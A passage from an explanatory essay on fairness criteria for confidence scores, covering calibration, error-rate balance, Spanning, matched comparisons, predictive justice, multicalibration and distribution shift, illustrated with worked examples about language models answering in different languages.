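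The equation also shows how far the gap in average scores must depart from the real difference between groups when errors are balanced. The gap in average scores equals the gap in base rates multiplied by 1 − (F + M), which is the average score for positives minus the average score for negatives. Suppose correct answers have an average confidence of 0.85 and wrong ones 0.60 in both languages. If the model is right 80% of the time in A and 50% in B, its average confidence is 0.80 in A and 0.725 in B. Accuracy differs by 30 points but confidence by only 7.5, so speakers of B would have little warning of how often the model is wrong in their language.

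The theorem applies to a single score that must meet both conditions. As Stewart and colleagues note, the method of Reich and Vijaykumar avoids this conflict because it requires only the decisions to have equal error rates. Grant's criterion also concerns decisions, so someone who accepts it can want the scores to track base rates without contradiction.

### Spanning

Nielsen and Stewart weaken calibration in a different way. Their criterion, Spanning, requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores given to its members. If a model is right 40% of the time in Tamil but never states a confidence below 60%, it fails Spanning. An evaluator can detect this from the Tamil results alone.

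Spanning can hold together with error-rate balance even when base rates differ. Nielsen and Stewart's simplest example has two groups of three people.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of positives | 2/3 | 2/3, 2/3 |
| Scores of negatives | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Base rate | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Average score | 4/9 | 5/9 |

Positives have an average score of 2/3 and negatives 1/3 in both groups, so errors are balanced, and both base rates lie within the range of scores. The scores are not calibrated, since everyone who scores 2/3 is a positive and everyone who scores 1/3 is a negative. They also fail base rate tracking, because their average is too high in group 1 and too low in group 2.

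This example is odd because anyone who noticed the pattern could relabel 2/3 as 1 and 1/3 as 0 and have a perfect predictor, which would satisfy all the criteria. Nielsen and Stewart also give an example with real mistakes, in which the predictor scores everyone 0 or 1 and misses half of the positives in each group. But scores of 0 and 1 make Spanning trivial, because every base rate lies between them. If we treat accepting an answer as a score of 1 and discarding it as 0, the adjustment that equalised both error rates in the running example also passes Spanning, even though it left 31% of the accepted answers in B wrong, compared with 10% in A.

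Nielsen and Stewart anticipate the objection that an algorithm could game their criterion by giving one member of each group a score of 0 and another a score of 1. They reply that these arbitrary scores might upset the balance of errors, and that nobody can guarantee meeting both criteria this way without knowing the outcomes in advance. This reply works for small groups and exact equality, but not for large test sets with any tolerance. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.65, then changes the confidence of one answer in each language to 0 and of another to 1. Spanning holds, and the average confidence of correct or wrong answers moves by at most about a third of a percentage point, but the confidence is still useless.

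Spanning is not presented as sufficient for fairness, and passing it establishes very little. It works best as a quick first check, because scores that fail it have a serious fault.

### Comparing matched cases

In *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, Beigang (2023) keeps both equalized odds and equal predictive value but applies them to matched groups. The evaluator pairs each member of one group with a member of the other who is similar in every relevant respect except group membership. If group membership has no effect of its own on the outcome, the matched groups should have about the same base rate, and the impossibility theorems no longer rule out meeting both criteria. Beigang argues that with ideal matching, a fair system passes both criteria and an unfair one fails both.

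Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, tried this on 8,732 COMPAS records from Broward County. They drew 1,000 pairs of Black and white defendants with the same sex, age, number of prior convictions and charge. They then drew another 1,000 pairs using broad bands for age and prior convictions. The table shows the gaps between Black and white defendants, in percentage points.

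| | All records | Exact pairs | Pairs in broad bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 22.4 | 8.4 | 12.5 |
| False negative rate | 20.0 | 5.5 | 17.0 |
| Predictive value | 5.1 | 2.6 | 7.2 |

Exact matching shrank all three gaps and brought the criteria closer together, but Black defendants still had the higher false positive rate. Matching in broad bands helped less and widened the gap in predictive value. Only 20% of the defendants in the exact pairs had more than one prior conviction, compared with 51% of all defendants, and some records appeared up to seven times. Honenberger and colleagues warn that matching can introduce biases.

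The proposal gives up comparing the groups as they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a deeper objection, that we may not be able to separate race from the traits that go with it. If being Black in a particular society partly consists in being poorer or facing more police attention, matching on income or prior convictions removes some of what the evaluator set out to study.

With a model's answers, however, matching questions across languages leaves the base rates unequal, because the language itself affects whether the model is right. Du and colleagues matched questions by translating them, and accuracy still fell from English to Tamil. Matching therefore cannot reconcile the criteria here, but it does give the evaluator a more useful estimate of how much worse the model does on the same question in another language.

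### Whether the model could do better

The proposals so far compare scores with outcomes. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone (2023) propose that a model is unjust if someone could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without disproportionately reducing it for advantaged ones.

Their argument rests on a claim about how societies produce knowledge:

1. From medical research to the census, our ways of representing the world tend to treat advantaged people as the normal case and so work better for them.
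2. This is partly a result of past injustice, and it helps to keep that injustice going.
3. People who build models therefore have a reason to put disadvantaged groups first, both to repair past wrongs and to avoid contributing to new ones.

One of their examples is exam-monitoring software that works worse for students with darker skin, partly because camera makers have treated lighter skin as normal. The first step of the argument is an empirical claim, and where that claim is false, the argument gives no reason to prioritise a group. The argument would not obviously apply to a wealthy country whose language has few speakers, even if a model answered poorly in that language.

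Lazar and Stone apply their principle to predictions, separately from the decisions people make with them. Hedden finds it more natural to call the action unfair than to call the score unfair. Lazar and Stone reply that we often justify a decision by pointing to the prediction behind it, which would be circular if we could judge the prediction only by the decisions it leads to. They suggest testing a model's performance over a range of reasonable thresholds and leaving the choice of threshold to whoever has the authority to decide.

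The coin case fits their view. They think its unequal error rates are innocent because the rates come from a statistical accident, with nothing at stake and no history of injustice. They consider a gap less unjust, or not unjust at all, when it has an innocent explanation, such as one group having more borderline cases. They consider it worse if past injustice caused it or if the organisation behind the model is powerful.

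Their principle never requires a developer to make one group worse off merely for equality, and it does not require equal accuracy. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) uses health predictions to explain why that matters. Even a model that does as well as possible for every group will usually do better for some than for others, because the groups' data differ. A gap alone therefore cannot show that a model is unfair. The evaluator also has to estimate how well a model could do for the group with worse results.

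How this principle applies depends largely on what counts as "disproportionate". Suppose extra training raises accuracy in B from 50% to 60% and lowers it in A from 80% to 79%. If users ask 100 questions in A for every question in B, the change loses ten correct answers for each one it gains. Someone maximising correct answers would reject it. Lazar and Stone could still favour it, because they describe their principle as political and not welfarist. But the principle does not specify how many lost answers in A would be too many.

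Critics doubt that performance is the right thing to measure. Zhang (2022), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, argues that equal accuracy is hard to measure and would not ensure equal justice. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two algorithms that both track patterns of crime and harm some groups more than others, and argues that predictive justice cannot fully explain why they seem morally different. These are objections to predictive justice as a complete theory of fairness in policing and the courts. Lazar and Stone agree that predictive justice is not the most important kind, and their principle can still identify one wrong among several.

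### Judging people and judging answers

Most of this literature concerns algorithms that allocate benefits and burdens, such as loans or bail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates these from algorithms that provide information, such as search engines and translation services. A model that answers questions is in the second group, which changes how strongly several of the arguments apply to it.

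The maker of a risk score can't change how often people reoffend, but a developer can make a model more accurate. The model in the running example satisfies base rate tracking because it is calibrated in both languages. Its confidence correctly reflects how much worse it is in B, but the service is still not fair, because speakers of B get a wrong answer half the time. Base rate tracking is therefore a weaker fairness criterion for answers than for people, though it remains a good test of honesty. Du and colleagues' models failed that test slightly, since their average confidence fell by 2.8 points less than their accuracy from English to Tamil.

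The airport objection is also unpersuasive here. There may be reasons to treat passengers alike when their risks differ, but users gain nothing from a model that expresses equal confidence in two languages when it is far less reliable in one of them.

The developer can change the base rates, so the impossibility theorems are less of an excuse. Suppose the developer improves the model in B so that it gives 500 answers a confidence of 0.9 and 500 a confidence of 0.4, and both remain calibrated.

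| | A | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Correct / wrong answers accepted | 720 / 80 | 180 / 20 | 450 / 50 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 4% | 14% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 64% | 31% |

Both gaps in error rates shrink, and nobody in A is worse off. An evaluator who looked only at the false positive rate in B would report that the model had got worse, even though its users receive 270 more correct answers and only 30 more wrong ones.

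The gap in accuracy can come from the questions each group asks rather than from how the model treats the groups. Suppose a model is right on 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, whoever asks. If 80% of engineers' questions are hard and only 20% of students' are, the model will be right 66% of the time for engineers and 84% for students. An engineer and a student who asked the same question would still be equally likely to get a right answer. This is closer to the courtroom, where the cases being scored differ between groups, and Hedden's defence of unequal error rates is stronger here.

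Du and colleagues matched the items across languages, which rules out that explanation for the gap they found. The models answered more of the items correctly in English, so they often had the knowledge they needed but failed to use it in Tamil. This is good evidence that the developers could improve accuracy in Tamil, though it doesn't show how much that would cost or whether performance in English would suffer.

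Users, rather than answers, have a claim to fair treatment, so an evaluator should pay attention to how errors are distributed among users. Rates calculated over answers can hide this. Suppose one person asks 900 of the 1,000 questions in B and gets a correct answer 55% of the time, while 100 others ask one question each and only five of them get a correct answer. Accuracy in B is still 50%, but 95 of the 101 users asked a single question and got a wrong answer.

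The older arguments apply in full when a model judges people. If a school uses a model to mark essays, a student who writes in a regional dialect has a claim to a fair mark, and Holm's and Grant's arguments about equal error rates bear directly on that claim. Under Lazar and Stone's principle, the student also has a complaint against the developer, who could have tested the model on essays in that dialect before selling it to the school.

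## Which users and tasks a criterion must hold for

The comparisons so far have taken the groups as given, usually two languages. But every answer belongs to many groups, and a model can meet a criterion across languages but not across topics. An evaluator who has chosen calibration or equal error rates must therefore still decide which groups it must hold for. This section keeps the criterion fixed and varies the groups, the reverse of what Matsui Smola and Smola did.

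### What a score means for one person

Hedden and others defend calibration within groups on the ground that a score then means the same thing whichever group a person belongs to. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration cannot deliver this:

1. A judge or lender reads a score as evidence about one person.
2. That person belongs to many groups, and the share of positives at a given score can differ from one group to another.
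3. An imperfect score is always miscalibrated within some group, such as the people who scored 0.8 and turned out negative.
4. Calibration within a chosen group therefore tells the judge how to read this person's score only if that group is the right one to judge the person by.
5. Defenders of calibration assume that it is, without giving an argument.

In Hu's example, everyone has a risk score of 8, which means an 80% risk. The table shows the share of positives in eight equal-sized groups.

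| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race and by age, since the average risk is 80% for Black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds. It is not calibrated by sex, because the average risk is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is white, 20 and female. Her risk is 80% based on her race alone, 67.5% based on her sex alone and 70% based on all three facts.

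This is the reference class problem, which Hu traces to John Venn and Hans Reichenbach. One proposal is to use the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics, which would give Emily 70%. But if we learn that Emily has a disability, the class shrinks again. The narrowest class contains only Emily, whose outcome is either positive or negative. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that the problem arises on every major interpretation of probability and doubts that anyone will solve it.

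Hu adds that a solution would not support the argument for calibration, because if we knew the right class for each person, we could look up its frequency and would not need calibration to interpret the score. This overlooks cases where a developer has detailed records but the judge sees only the score. A calibrated score is then a way to pass on what the developer knows.

The problem also affects the other criteria. Under base rate tracking, it is unfair to score white loan applicants as much safer than Black applicants if the two groups default at similar rates. Hu replies that similar group rates don't show that two individual applicants are equally risky unless race is the right reference class for both.

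The same is true of error rates. The security tool in the earlier example wrongly refuses 80 of 900 legitimate requests, or 8.9%. Suppose that 275 of those requests mention malware and the tool refuses 55 of them (20%), while it refuses 25 of the other 625 (4%). A specialist with a legitimate question about malware belongs both to the group of all legitimate users, with a rate of 8.9%, and to the group asking about malware, with a rate of 20%. Equalising the overall rates of the security and office tools would not give this specialist the same chance of an answer as an office worker. Hu reports that Clinton Castro and Michele Loi raise this objection to Holm, who defended equal error rates as a way to give people equal chances.

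### Reasons for choosing one group over another

A defender of calibration can give up the claim about individuals and say only that a randomly chosen man and a randomly chosen woman who both score 8 have the same chance of being positive. Hu thinks this offers little comfort to the person being scored. The weaker claim is more useful to a hospital that asks a model thousands of questions in Tamil, because the hospital's results depend on the average.

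Hedden is concerned with something in between, unfairness to individuals because of their group. Hu rightly objects that no statistic can show that someone's group is the reason for a wrong score, but an evaluator of a language model can also run an experiment with matched translations, as Du and colleagues did.

Benjamin Eva would select groups by their social and historical importance, and gives the example of an insurer that scores drivers by credit history alone.

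| | Accident rate | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

Among drivers with the same score, old drivers are safer than young ones if their credit is good and riskier if it is bad. These differences offset each other, so Eva considers the scores fair to both ages. Hu replies that a careful old driver gains nothing when another old driver is treated leniently. The scores also penalise young drivers for bad credit, even though it is unrelated to their accidents. Hu's objection is persuasive, and it suggests that we can use history to choose which groups to include in a test, but not to excuse errors within those groups.

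Past discrimination is also an incomplete guide to which groups a criterion must hold for. Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, argues that current deprivation matters too, and borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen. People who wear size 8 shoes are not a significant group today, but would become one if size 8 shoes were almost impossible to find. Stewart also notes that ProPublica found a disparity in error rates between women and men in the Broward County data, similar in size to the one between Black and white defendants that made COMPAS famous.

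The decision can also determine which groups a criterion must hold for. A clinic deciding whether to let a model answer questions about appointments, drug doses or both needs to know whether the model's confidence is accurate for each topic, because an average over both could be misleading about either.

The best reason to require a model's stated confidence to be calibrated within a group is that users can tell when they are in that group. Someone who asks a medical question in Tamil knows the language and the topic, so they could learn that the model's figure is wrong for such questions. Calibration within every group that users can recognise removes errors of this kind. Hu's argument does not refute this reason, because the reason does not depend on any one group being the right one.

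### Conflicts between groupings

Requiring a criterion to hold for every possible group is unworkable. Stewart proves that a score is calibrated for all groupings only if it is perfect. A single answer counts as a group, and its success rate is either 0 or 1, so its confidence must be the same number. Allowing a tolerance barely helps, because if calibration must hold within 0.1 for every group, every correct answer needs a confidence of at least 0.9 and every wrong answer needs one of at most 0.1.

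For equal error rates, measured by average scores, the corresponding condition is that all positives have the same score and all negatives have the same score. The only models that meet it are those that give every answer the same score, such as 0.7, and those that separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

Even two groupings can conflict. Stewart's smallest example has three people and is easy to restate for answers:

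- a correct answer in English about medicine;
- a wrong answer in English about law;
- a correct answer in Tamil about medicine.

A model that gives both English answers a confidence of 0.5 and the Tamil answer a confidence of 1 is imperfect but calibrated by language. It is miscalibrated by topic, because the only law answer has a confidence of 0.5 and is wrong. Only confidences of 1, 0 and 1, which are perfect predictions, are calibrated by both language and topic. Another of Stewart's examples has six people grouped in three ways. Only a perfect score is calibrated for all three groupings, even though every group contains both positives and negatives.

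These conflicts arise only when the groups are very small. If each combination of language and topic had hundreds of answers, the developer could set the confidence for each combination to its success rate. The confidence would then be calibrated both by language and by topic without being perfect.

A more practical danger is that a model meets a criterion when each grouping is checked separately but fails it where the groupings intersect. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.7 to all of the following answers.

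| Correct answers | Medicine | Law | Both topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 140 of 200 |
| Tamil | 50 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 140 of 200 |
| Both languages | 140 of 200 | 140 of 200 | 280 of 400 |

The model is calibrated in English, Tamil, medicine and law when each is measured separately, because its average confidence matches its 70% accuracy. But its confidence is off by 20 points in every combination of language and subject. It is overconfident on medical questions in Tamil, so the people who ask them trust it far too much.

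Stewart connects such cases to *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, which the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used to explain intersectionality. General Motors hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in layoffs based on seniority. The court would consider discrimination by race or by sex but not a combination of the two, and noted that the company had employed women before 1964.

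A model that is calibrated for every combination of language, topic and kind of user is also calibrated for each language and each topic, but the number of combinations makes this difficult to test. With 14 languages, 50 topics and 10 kinds of user, there are 7,000 combinations, and testing 100 answers in each would require 700,000 in total.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, covers a large collection of overlapping groups, as a compromise between a few chosen groups and all possible ones. Okoroafor (2026) points out in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* that recalibrating each group separately fails when groups overlap. For example, a medical question in Tamil belongs to both the Tamil group and the medical group, which may need different corrections.

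The usual method alternates between auditing the scores and correcting them:

1. For every group and every level of confidence, compare the confidence with the share of answers that are right.
2. Square each gap and multiply it by the share of all answers that it covers.
3. Where the result is largest, replace the confidence with the observed success rate.
4. Repeat until the error in every group is within the tolerance.

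Suppose a model gives 100 answers in each combination of language and topic, all with a confidence of 0.7. The success rates are 90% for English medicine, 70% for English law, 70% for Tamil medicine and 50% for Tamil law. The collection contains only four groups: English, Tamil, medicine and law.

| Correction | English medicine | English law | Tamil medicine | Tamil law | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
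| None | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2100 |
| English at 0.7 becomes 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2050 |
| Law at 0.7 becomes 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1950 |
| Medicine at 0.8 becomes 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1925 |
| Law at 0.8 becomes 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1900 |

Each correction lowers the Brier score by exactly the quantity computed in step 2, so the process must end. Here the process finds the right confidence for all four combinations, though none of them was in the collection.

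Multicalibration would not improve the model in the earlier table if the collection contained only English, Tamil, medicine and law, because the model was already calibrated on each of them. The evaluator would have to add the combinations of language and subject to the collection. This is why Hu regards multicalibration as progress on fairness only to the extent that the collection contains the right reference classes.

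Small groups get the least protection because the standard measures of error weight each group's gap between confidence and accuracy by its share of all cases. If Tamil medical questions make up 1% of the test set and the model's confidence in them is 50 points too high, the group's weighted error is only 0.005, which would pass a tolerance of 0.01. An evaluator who cares about a small group should also report its unweighted gap.

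Multicalibration also needs more data than ordinary calibration. Ordinary calibration takes on the order of 1/ε² labelled examples to bring the error down to ε, because a constant score equal to the overall average is enough. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration takes about 1/ε³ when the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.05 would take 400 examples for ordinary calibration and 8,000 for multicalibration. If the number of groups is fixed at k, multicalibration also takes about 1/ε², because the groups divide the cases into at most 2ᵏ cells and the developer can use the average in each cell as the score. But ten groups can create 1,024 cells. With more than two possible outcomes, such as five grades of answer, the number of examples needed rises exponentially with the number of outcomes, according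 to *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022).

Computation is another obstacle. The methods that need the fewest examples list every group in the collection, which is impossible if the collection contains, for example, every group that a small decision tree could define. Okoroafor's method instead uses a search routine to find a group where the score does badly. It needs about d/ε³ examples, where d measures the richness of the collection, while listing needs about 1/ε³ + d/ε². If d is 100 and ε is 0.1, the search method needs roughly 100,000 examples and listing needs 11,000.

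Okoroafor also shows that for some collections of groups, it is easier to train a multicalibrated predictor than to measure the error of somebody else's, which matters to regulators and outside evaluators. The auditor has to find the group with the largest total error, and the model may be overconfident at some levels of confidence and underconfident at others, so Okoroafor's method of estimating this total takes 1,024 searches when there are ten levels. Under a stricter criterion, swap multicalibration, the auditor can choose the worst group separately at each level, which takes only 20 searches. A model that passes the stricter test also passes the ordinary one, so an auditor could start with the stricter test.

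### Groups based on the model's reasoning

Detommaso and colleagues (2024) applied multicalibration to language models, grouping questions by topic. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) adds groups based on the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The paper uses the term "externally important" for topics such as medicine, where errors are harmful in themselves. A reasoning-based group, such as answers in which the model hesitated, needs no guarantee for its own sake, but it is "internally important" if it reveals errors that grouping by topic hides.

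They tested Qwen3-8B, a small model, on two sets of multiple-choice questions (MMLU and MMLU-Pro) and two of short factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA). They got the initial confidence by asking the model whether its answer was true or false. A second model, Gemma4-31B, read only the reasoning and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or seriously considered two answers. Each of these ten questions defined a group. The table gives Brier scores on answers they had not used for fitting.

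| Groups used for the correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| All answers as one group | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Most of the improvement comes from ordinary recalibration, which needs no groups. Adding reasoning to topics lowered the Brier score by a further 4.5% to 15%.

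Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in an average. Among computer security answers with a corrected confidence between 70% and 80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so the model appeared well calibrated. But it was right only 50% of the time when it had considered several plausible answers, and 90.6% of the time otherwise. Fedorova and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, and it includes fewer than 100 answers, so the Brier scores are better evidence.

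Reasoning groups can't replace topic groups. On PopQA, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst topic was 0.436 after ordinary recalibration, 0.192 with reasoning groups alone and 0.090 with topic groups. Even 0.090 means a typical gap of 30 percentage points, though some of that gap is probably due to chance, because the smallest topics had only about 40 test answers.

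The written reasoning only has to have a stable statistical connection with the errors. It need not faithfully describe how the model reached its answer. The team also kept the corrected confidence out of training, so training did not reward the model for disguising its reasoning.

Adding a group can make the final Brier score worse, as Fedorova and colleagues show with a constructed example. The new correction gives one set of answers the same confidence as another set with a different success rate. Their errors then partly cancel, so the process stops too early.

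### Looking for groups that nobody has listed

All these methods require someone to define the groups first. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, instead infer the groups from the data. Their method subtracts each answer's confidence from its outcome and learns a map that places questions with similar errors close together. It then averages the errors in each neighbourhood. The model is overconfident where the average is negative and underconfident where it is positive.

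A flexible enough map could put every question in its own neighbourhood, where the "average" would be a single right or wrong answer. This is Stewart's problem of one-member groups. The method therefore penalises small neighbourhoods, and the researchers used held-out questions to measure calibration in the regions it found. In a simulation where they planted hidden errors, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true values.

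They then applied the method to 12 language models on four data sets, making 48 pairs. In 18 of these pairs, calibration error in the worse of the two regions (overconfident and underconfident) was at least six points higher than in the data as a whole. On average, these regions contained 41% of the test cases. Calibration also became more uneven as model size increased in several model families, so larger models may need this kind of audit more.

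Corrections that used only the confidence score reduced overall error but often increased it where the model had been well calibrated. Corrections by region reduced error in both the overconfident and underconfident regions without that side effect.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied base models, which have not had the further training that turns them into assistants, so the figure of 18 out of 48 may not hold for the products people use. The method also doesn't show what the cases in a region have in common. A developer can still correct the confidence there, but a user cannot tell whether a question falls in such a region. An evaluator would have to examine the questions before concluding that some identifiable group of people is worse off.

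### Different wordings and different answers

A confidence estimate should stay the same when a prompt is reworded, if the answer also stays the same. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, using 10 ways of estimating confidence, 11 models and four sets of English questions. For each question, they varied only the instruction, wording it in 10 ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They measured robustness as one minus the average standard deviation of the confidence across wordings that produced equivalent answers.

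They also drew ten answers to each question from the same model. Stability measures whether answers with the same meaning get the same confidence. Sensitivity measures how much more the confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between equivalent ones. The table gives averages over the 11 models for four of the methods on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Source of the confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
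|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in words | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Probability given to "True" | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Internal state after the question | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Internal state after the answer | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.21 |

Rewording the instruction changed stated confidence by only about one percentage point, although larger changes, such as rephrasing the question itself, might have had more effect. Strikingly, when a model gave two conflicting answers to the same question, its stated confidence was nearly the same for both.

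The best-calibrated method in the table reads the model's internal state before the model answers, so it can only estimate how hard the question is. Xia and colleagues simulated a predictor of this kind that was given the exact difficulty of every question. Its calibration error was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83, but its sensitivity was zero. If a model answers a question correctly in seven tries out of ten, this predictor gives all ten answers a score of 0.7, including the three wrong ones.

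Such a predictor would pass a multicalibration test for any collection of languages, topics or users, because those groupings keep all the answers to a question in the same group. An evaluator can detect the fault by sampling several answers to each question and testing calibration separately for common and rare answers.

Sensitivity also has a weakness, because it rewards any difference in confidence between answers, even if the wrong answer gets more. In the simulation, a predictor that assigned 0 or 1 at random, with odds set by the difficulty of the question, had a sensitivity of 0.18, the same as the probability given to "True" on SciQ. Its stability was only 0.72, which revealed the problem. An evaluator who has an answer key can check how often the right answer gets more confidence than a wrong answer to the same question.

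## What happens when the population changes

Calibration and error rates describe a model together with a set of questions, and users rarely ask the questions in the benchmark. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when tested in language A, but only 50% of the time in that language after release. The benchmark and the deployment are then two groups with different base rates, so by the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, an imperfect model can't be calibrated in both groups and also have balanced errors across them. Which measurement still holds after release depends on why accuracy fell.

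### Two ways to lose 30 points of accuracy

Users might start asking harder questions. Answers given with 0.9 confidence are still right 90% of the time, and answers given with 0.4 confidence are still right 40% of the time, but there are now 200 answers at 0.9 and 800 at 0.4, exactly as in language B.

Alternatively, wrong answers might become more common without any change in how confident the model is when it is right or wrong. The model still gives a confidence of 0.9 to 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, but half of its answers are now wrong.

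| | Benchmark | Harder questions | More wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at 0.9: correct / wrong | 720 / 80 | 180 / 20 | 450 / 200 |
| Answers at 0.4: correct / wrong | 80 / 120 | 320 / 480 | 50 / 300 |
| Share correct at 0.9 | 90% | 90% | 69% |
| Share correct at 0.4 | 40% | 40% | 14% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 4% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 64% | 10% |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

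A user who trusts the stated confidence is safe if the questions got harder, but if wrong answers became more common, an answer marked 0.9 is wrong three times as often as the user expects. A developer who relies on the benchmark's error rates is safe in the second case, but if the questions got harder, the application would discard 64% of correct answers instead of 10%.

Let X be everything the score depends on, here the question and the model's answer, and let Y be whether the answer is correct. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, gives the standard definitions:

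- **Covariate shift:** P(X) changes, but P(Y given X) stays the same.
- **Label shift:** P(Y) changes, but P(X given Y) stays the same.

The harder questions are a covariate shift, and the extra wrong answers are a label shift. Label shift doesn't change the error rates, because the score depends only on X. If correct answers have the same mix of X as before, they also have the same mix of scores, and the same is true of wrong answers.

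Label shift ruins calibration, but a developer can easily restore it knowing only the new accuracy. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds at each confidence by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old. In the example, the overall odds of a correct answer fall from 4 to 1, so the developer divides by four. Odds of 9 at a confidence of 0.9 become 2.25, or 69%, and odds of 2/3 at 0.4 become 1/6, or 14%.

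### Which kind of change to expect

Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, argues that a change in population affects either a model's calibration or its error rates, depending on whether the model predicts causes from effects or effects from causes. Predicting heart attacks from age and cholesterol means reasoning from causes to an effect. A hospital sees older patients than a family doctor does, but two patients with the same age and cholesterol should have the same risk in either place, so moving the model from one to the other changes its error rates but not its calibration. Inferring pneumonia from temperature means reasoning from an effect to its cause. An epidemic makes pneumonia more common without changing how it affects temperature, which is called label shift, so the model's calibration changes but its error rates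 don't. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) adds that label shift makes no sense in weather forecasting, since tomorrow's rain does not cause today's atmospheric conditions.

Van Amsterdam tested part of this theory on 1,170 validation studies of 342 models for heart disease. As predicted, the relative change in AUROC between the original study and later ones varied more for models that forecast disease than for models that diagnose it, with about eight times the variance. But only 16 of the studies concerned diagnostic models, and the data included no usable figures on calibration. Reviews of diagnostic models have found that error rates do vary with how common the disease is, perhaps because places with more disease also have more severe cases.

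By this reasoning, a model's confidence in its answers resembles a forecast. The question and the answer together determine whether the answer is correct, so calibration is the measure more likely to carry over if the mix of questions changes. A misconduct detector is closer to a diagnosis because misconduct leaves the traces it detects, so its error rates are more likely to carry over than its predictive value.

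### When a calibrated score is too coarse

Calibration can fail even under covariate shift. Suppose that half of the 800 answers at 0.9 concern common drugs and are always right, while the other half concern rare drugs and are right 80% of the time. Together they are right 90% of the time, which matches the stated confidence. If a specialist clinic asks only about rare drugs, the model's answers at 0.9 will be right only 80% of the time, even though it is as reliable as before on each question.

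Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that, under covariate shift, the success rate at a given score stays the same if and only if the cases with that score have the same average true probability in both populations. The populations can otherwise be very different.

A score that equals the true probability for every input always meets this condition, and van Amsterdam's proof that a score stays calibrated assumes such a score. At the other extreme, a model that gives every answer in A a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated on the benchmark, but its confidence is 30 points too high once accuracy falls to 50%. A score that gives very different cases the same value is unlikely to remain calibrated when the mix of cases changes, which is another reason not to rely on calibration alone.

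Evaluators can't normally check the stronger property, because a real case has one outcome and its true probability is unknown. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *ProbabilityBench* by simulating peer review, credit risk and secret messages between AI agents. They designed the process behind each outcome, so they could calculate, for instance, that the company described in one memo had a 12.3% chance of default. For real questions, the nearest substitute is multicalibration. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) shows that multicalibration protects accuracy under covariate shift, though this depends on choosing the right groups. In the example, the developer would have to calibrate answers about common and rare drugs separately.

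Another remedy is to reweight the benchmark to match the deployment, as *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) proposes. If rare drugs come up twice as often in the deployment as in the benchmark, each benchmark answer about them counts twice. This requires no graded answers from the deployment, but it can be unstable, as Dong and colleagues point out. If a topic makes up 1% of a 1,000-question benchmark and half of the deployment, ten answers will carry half of the weight. And if the benchmark has no questions in Tamil, reweighting can't show how the model does in Tamil.

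### When neither measurement carries over

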